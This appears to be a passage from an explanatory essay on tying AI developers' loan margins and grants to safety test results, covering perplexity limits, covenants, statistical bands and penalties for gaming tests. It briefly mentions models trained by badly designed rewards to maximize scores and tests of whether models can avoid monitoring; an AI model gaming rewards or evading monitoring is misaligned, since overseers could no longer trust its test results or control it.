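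A score applies only to the version of a system that was tested. Retesting after every update addresses this, but the contract has to define what counts as an update. New weights clearly should count, and so should weakening the safeguards or letting the model use new tools. A full risk study like SaferAI's would take too long to repeat after every update.

It would be cheaper to run a short automatic test after each update and a full one only if the result changed by more than an agreed amount. AI can also reduce the cost of maintaining the tests. OpenAI used an automated filter to narrow the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to 286 for its engineers to review more closely.

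### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that he thinks will stay informative as new benchmarks replace old ones. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The average of −ln(probability of the correct token) is the log-perplexity, or loss. A loss of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, because e^0.99 ≈ 2.7.

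OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says nobody knows what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

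His argument is strongest where benchmarks fall short. They can measure only the abilities that somebody thought to test, and most of the tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were useless by the time of GPT-4. A fall in loss can be an early sign that new abilities are coming, even when nobody yet knows what to look for.

In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家 reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

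| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also argued that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. A limit on pretraining alone might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train models to maximize scores. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether models can avoid monitoring, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

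Pachocki had already conceded part of this. He wrote that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity, that companies use different data, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The two disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. Kaplan's figures are good evidence against using loss alone, but the capability index he prefers depends on benchmarks that saturate and leak, the problems Pachocki hoped to avoid.

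Others doubt that companies can compare their perplexity scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said the scores are not directly comparable. The article adds that Pachocki proposed no initial limit or date. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the result, but he still finds the measure useful.

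Comparability would matter less for a loan, because the lender could compare a developer's new model with its previous one on the same text. Neither loss nor a capability index measures safety, so the interest rate should not depend on either. The lender could instead use them to decide when to order a new safety test. With GPT-4o as the baseline, a rule requiring a retest when loss fell by 0.02 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o1 or o3. A rule requiring one when the index rose by five points would have applied to all three. Loss is available earlier, before reinforcement learning begins, so a lender could use it to book the evaluators and use the index to decide how much they need to test.

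## A worked example: a $10 billion loan priced on safety tests

A lender can write a loan that accounts for these weaknesses in test scores, though the incentive it creates will be smaller than supporters might hope. Suppose a group of banks lends $10 billion for five years to a company that trains its own models. Every number in this loan is illustrative, including the chances of default and disaster. Figures from real deals come with their sources.

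The developer draws all the money at once and pays a margin of 200 basis points. It has a 1% chance of default each year, and the banks would lose 60% of their money if it defaulted. Their expected loss is therefore 60 basis points a year, and the other 140 cover their costs and profit.

### Duties that are covenants

The developer promises to give evaluators access and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The banks choose the evaluators, who run tests after each major release and at least every six months, using new attacks each time on the same model that customers use. The developer's promises are covenants because, if breaking them only raised the interest rate slightly, the developer might accept the higher rate to keep evaluators out just when there was a problem to find.

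Lenders seldom treat a broken sustainability promise as a default. The template clauses of the Loan Market Association (LMA), a trade body, instead move the margin to its highest level after a breach, according to Slaughter and May's *Borrower's guide to sustainability linked loan terms*. One reason, given in The Chancery Lane Project's model clauses, *Sustainability linked loans*, is that the threat of default may discourage borrowers from accepting ambitious targets.

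That reasoning applies to a disappointing score, which a developer can't fully control, but not to a hidden incident. In this loan, a missing test or a refusal of access therefore raises the margin to its top level at once and becomes a default after 60 days. Concealing a serious incident is an immediate default. The LMA template offers a precedent for punishing false claims this severely, since a borrower is in default if it keeps advertising its loan as sustainability-linked after the loan has lost that label.

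Some sustainability-linked loans also have a "controversy" clause, which raises the margin to the top level after an event such as an oil spill, even if the borrower has met its targets. Such a clause would give an AI developer a reason not to report incidents. In this example, the margin stays the same if the developer reports an incident on time and fixes the problem.

Banks might struggle to get even these covenants. In June 2026 Anthropic resisted giving financial information to lenders considering about $4.5 billion of notes that depended on its credit, and some declined to take part, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. The deal went ahead without them, and a developer that can borrow billions without disclosing its finances has little need to let lenders examine its models.

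### Safeguards set the margin

The margin depends on how many of 400 new attacks the developer's safeguards block. The evaluators use capability results to choose which attacks to run and how soon to return, but these results never affect the margin, because a discount for low scores would reward weak testing.

LMA's *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) asks borrowers to provide at least three years of past results where possible, so that lenders can judge whether a target is ambitious. Few AI developers would have three years of results on one test. The guidance also lets the parties sign first and agree on targets within 12 months, provided they do not call the loan sustainability-linked before then. In this example, the parties use the first year to set a baseline, which is a block rate of 95%. The margin can change from the second year, and a clause lets the parties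 reset the targets if the test changes.

### Six basis points or a hundred

Suppose that strong safeguards cut the yearly chance of default from 1% to 0.9%. They also cut the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost other people $100 billion by 0.1 percentage points. The value of the same safeguards then depends on whose losses count:

| Illustrative value of strong safeguards | To the banks | To other people |
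|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of a loss | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Size of the loss | $6 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected saving per year | $6 million | $100 million |
| As a share of the loan | 6 basis points | 100 basis points |

The banks can offer a discount of 6 basis points without losing money. That is about the size of the discounts in sustainability-linked loans, but small compared with what lenders charge for ordinary credit risk. Anthropic has a five-year, $15 billion credit facility whose margin would run from 75 basis points with an A rating to 125 with a BBB− rating, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Those ratings are four notches apart, so each notch changes the margin by about 12.5 basis points on average, roughly twice the safety discount.

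A discount of 100 basis points would cost the banks $94 million a year more than it saved them. Charging developers with weak safeguards an extra 94 basis points would not solve this, because those developers would borrow from a bank that counted only its own losses. All these figures depend on the estimate of 0.1 points, which could easily be several times too high or too low.

A government could pay the $94 million, or it could offer a guarantee and withdraw it after a failed test. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* shows how much a guarantee can be worth. Notes backed by the chip maker Broadcom yielded 5.75%, while junior notes that relied on Anthropic's own credit paid 8.5%. Part of that gap reflects the junior notes' lower repayment priority, but even a guarantee that cut the rate by one percentage point would supply the full 100 basis points. In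 return, taxpayers would take on the banks' expected loss of $60 million a year, and the banks would lose any financial reason to care whether the developer was safe.

Liability law could make the developer bear more of the harm, but if it were worth $30 billion, it could pay at most $30 billion of the $100 billion. Preventing the disaster would therefore save it no more than $30 million a year in expected damages. Liability would also raise the banks' fair discount slightly, to 9 basis points, if victims' claims left less money for lenders and the banks lost 90% in such a default instead of 60%. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the remaining harm.

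Regulation can require strong safeguards without anyone having to fund a discount on the loan. The cost falls on developers and their customers, and a developer cannot avoid the rule by changing banks. If regulators can measure safeguards well enough to enforce such a rule, tying the loan to safety tests adds little except a second group of people checking the safeguards.

### The safety work that no test measures

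Even a government willing to pay for the whole 100 basis points might be wise to offer less. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes the classic argument that when an employer can measure only some of a person's tasks, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the others. In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner can see whether a building contractor finishes on time but cannot measure care or courtesy. If the unmeasured work is essential and both kinds of work draw on the same limited effort, the best contract in the model pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

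Blocking known kinds of attack is the measured task here. The unmeasured work includes looking for dangers that nobody has yet built a test for. With one task of each kind, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward amounts to

reward = (*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂) / (1 + *n*)

*B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work and *B*₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. Each extra unit of measured work displaces *k* units of unmeasured work. *n* grows with measurement noise and with the developer's dislike of risk.

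Suppose that *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 1.5, *k* is 0.5 and noise does not matter. The reward should then be 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, a quarter of what it would be if no other work suffered. This reduces the step from 100 basis points to 25, or $25 million a year. If the unmeasured work were twice as valuable as the measured work, the reward should be zero. If the two kinds of work helped each other, *k* would be negative and the reward should be larger than 100 basis points. This could happen if better monitoring both blocked attacks and revealed new dangers.

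The argument for a small reward assumes that the developer already does some unmeasured safety work without being paid for it, since otherwise the reward could not divert effort from that work. The argument also depends on whether the developer can hire more people. The workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model have limited attention, while a company can expand its staff, though experienced safety researchers and computing time may both be scarce.

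They recommend grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A developer could give one team a bonus for the block rate and a second team a fixed budget to look for untested dangers. A covenant could stop the developer from moving people from the second team to the first. They also point out that restrictions can replace rewards where performance is hard to measure, which is another reason to require access and incident reporting through covenants.

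A safety discount also has to compete with other incentives in the developer's contracts. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, rising to 13% if it misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). That four-point increase is 16 times the 25 basis points in the example. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie another $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Weakening competing incentives can strengthen the incentive for safety, so a funder concerned about safety might achieve more by softening a revenue condition than by adding a discount.

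### A band in which the margin stays the same

The step of 25 basis points needs a rule for when it applies, and the test result is partly a matter of chance. If safeguards truly block 95% of attacks, the standard error over 400 independent attempts is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

so about 95% of results will fall within roughly 2 points of the true rate. With a single threshold at 95%, a developer whose safeguards were exactly that good would fail 44% of its tests.

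The loan therefore leaves the margin unchanged when the score is between 93% and 97%, as many sustainability-linked loans do within a neutral range. *On the Pricing of Performance Sensitive Debt* points out that fixed steps are also easier to run than a sliding scale, which changes the interest rate with every small movement in the score.

The last three columns of the next table give the chance of each result for developers whose safeguards truly block 98%, 95% and 90% of attacks.

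| Attacks blocked in the test | Change in margin | Yearly effect on the developer | True rate 98% | True rate 95% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% or more | −25 basis points | Saves $25 million | 93.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Between 93% and 97% | None | None | 6.2% | 91.6% | 1.5% |
| 93% or less | +25 basis points | Pays $25 million | 0.0% | 4.8% | 98.5% |

The band protects an average developer from bad luck, but it also makes the discount harder to earn. A developer whose safeguards truly block 97% of attacks would earn the discount only about 58% of the time. Running 1,600 attempts would halve the error to about 1 point, and the band could then shrink to between 94% and 96%.

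Extra attempts add less information if they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the evaluators try 20 variations of each of 20 methods of attack, and the results within each method have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 attempts are then only as informative as about 60 independent ones, and the error grows to about 5.5 points either way, which is wider than the whole band. The contract should therefore specify the number of different methods as well as the number of attempts.

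### Penalties for gaming

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes answers to statewide tests in 1989 to improve her performance rating. A developer that obtained the evaluators' attacks in advance could cheat in much the same way. Moving from the neutral band to the discount would save it $25 million in a year on this loan.

If the banks detect gaming one time in five, an expected penalty larger than the gain requires

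0.2 × penalty > $25 million, so penalty > $125 million

Under the LMA template, a borrower whose certificate turns out to be wrong pays the lenders the interest they should have received. That is fair after an honest mistake, but it is far from enough to deter a developer from gaming the test on purpose. With a one-in-five chance of having to repay the $25 million discount, the developer would still gain $20 million on average.

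The penalty should also be a multiple of the gain instead of a fixed sum. A developer that gamed the tests to move from the lowest band to the highest would gain $50 million, so a $125 million penalty would not deter it. A penalty of six times the gain would work in both cases, as long as the banks detect one attempt in five.

A large penalty may be hard to collect. The developer might be short of money when it falls due, and English and American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the lenders' loss. The banks could ask for a deposit, though $125 million would be 1.25% of the loan. Catching more gaming may be easier. If evaluators with access to training records detected half of all attempts, a penalty just above $50 million would be enough to deter gaming.

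### Harm from a higher rate

Raising a developer's interest rate after a bad test takes money from it when it needs to repair its safeguards. *Performance-Sensitive Debt* (Manso, Strulovici and Tchistyi, 2010) examines a similar problem in ordinary loans, using a model of a company whose shareholders decide when to stop supporting it and let it default. If the interest rate rises as the company weakens, the shareholders give up earlier than they would with a fixed-rate loan that raised the same amount, because the payments are highest when the company's prospects are worst. In one calculation, a gap of 100 basis points between the rates for the best and worst credit ratings made the company default at a 3% higher asset value.

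The rates after a good and a bad test differ by only 50 basis points in this loan, and a developer can fail a safety test while its finances are healthy. The danger is greater when a developer fails a test and is short of money at the same time, for instance if it cuts its safety staff because it is running out of money, or if an incident drives away its customers. Describing the higher rate as a lost discount would not help, because a loan that starts at 225 basis points and falls to 175 after a good test costs the same after each result as one that starts at 200 and moves by 25 either way.

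The higher rate would also burden a smaller developer more. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to UA.News, so an extra $25 million a year would not prevent it from repairing anything. A smaller company with a $1 billion loan on the same terms would pay an extra $2.5 million a year, which would equal a quarter of its safety budget if it spent $10 million a year on safety.

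The higher rate should at least end as soon as the developer has fixed the fault. Slaughter and May explain that some contracts treat a breach as continuing until the lenders waive it, even if the borrower has fixed it. In this loan, the extra interest stops when the developer passes a new test. A developer that passed in three months instead of a year would save about $19 million, which gives it a reason to fix the fault quickly.

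The banks could also add the extra interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash. Rijo reports that interest on Anthropic's Broadcom notes works this way. The developer keeps more cash for now, but the extra interest compounds. On $1 billion of notes held for five years, charging 13% interest instead of 9% would add about $304 million to the final debt.

The extra interest could also go into an escrow account, from which the developer can pay for agreed repairs. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Responsible Capital* describes a similar arrangement in sustainability-linked loans, where the borrower sets the money aside for an environmental project. It also describes loans in which the money goes to charity, but the lender then has to check that the charity uses it well. Both arrangements take extra work, and some lenders simply keep the interest. A lender to an AI developer could check the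 spending more easily, because a second test would show whether the repair worked.

Escrow weakens the penalty, however, because the developer would have had to pay for the repair anyway. A government grant towards repairs would weaken it further. Suppose a repair costs $20 million:

| What the developer does | What it pays |
|---|---|
| Repairs the fault before the test | $20 million |
| Fails, and pays for the repair from escrow | $25 million if the remaining $5 million goes to independent research |
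| Fails, and a grant covers half the repair | $10 million if the banks return what is left in escrow |

In the last case, the developer does better by waiting to fail. The banks should therefore never return the leftover money, and any repair grant should be small enough that repairing early still costs the developer less.

Manso and colleagues argue that strong companies choose loans with performance-based rates, despite the harm rising rates can do, to distinguish themselves from weak companies. Of 5,020 American bank loans from 1995 to 2005, about 40% had such rates. Borrowers with these loans were 20.1% more likely than others to have a better credit rating a year later.

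AI developers would sort themselves in the same way. A developer whose safeguards truly block 98% of attacks would expect to save about $23 million a year with this loan, while one whose safeguards block 90% would expect to pay about $25 million more. If the banks also offered an ordinary loan at 200 basis points, the weaker developer would take it, and the banks would learn something about its safeguards without running a test. But a government that paid for most of the discount might be rewarding developers for safeguards they already had.

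### The same conditions in a grant

A government could bypass the banks and pay a developer $100 million in equal tranches every six months for five years. A failed test would not increase the developer's debt payments, so it could not hasten default in the way Manso and colleagues describe.

The developer would receive $7.5 million of each $10 million tranche as long as it gave evaluators access and reported incidents. It would receive the other $2.5 million only if its safeguards blocked at least 97% of new attacks. If they fell short, it could still earn that money by repairing the fault and passing a new test within six months. The fixed $7.5 million follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice, since it can pay for safety work that no test measures.

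Splitting the tranche also makes gaming easier to deter. If the whole tranche depended on the score, a developer that expected to fail every test could game one, gain $10 million and at worst have to pay it back. With the split, a gamed test gains it only $2.5 million, so at a detection rate of one in five, the penalty has to exceed $12.5 million. Reclaiming the $2.5 million and cancelling the next two fixed payments would cost the developer $17.5 million, even if it never passed a test. This threat disappears as the grant runs out, so the government should hold back the last two fixed payments until a final audit.

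In this example, the government would pay up to $20 million a year for safeguards worth $100 million a year to other people. That is a bargain only if the developer would not have built them without the grant. If four out of five recipients would have built them anyway, the government spends $100 million a year for each additional set of safeguards and breaks even. It could reduce that share by choosing applicants with low initial scores and paying for improvement, but developers would then have a reason to do badly on the first test.
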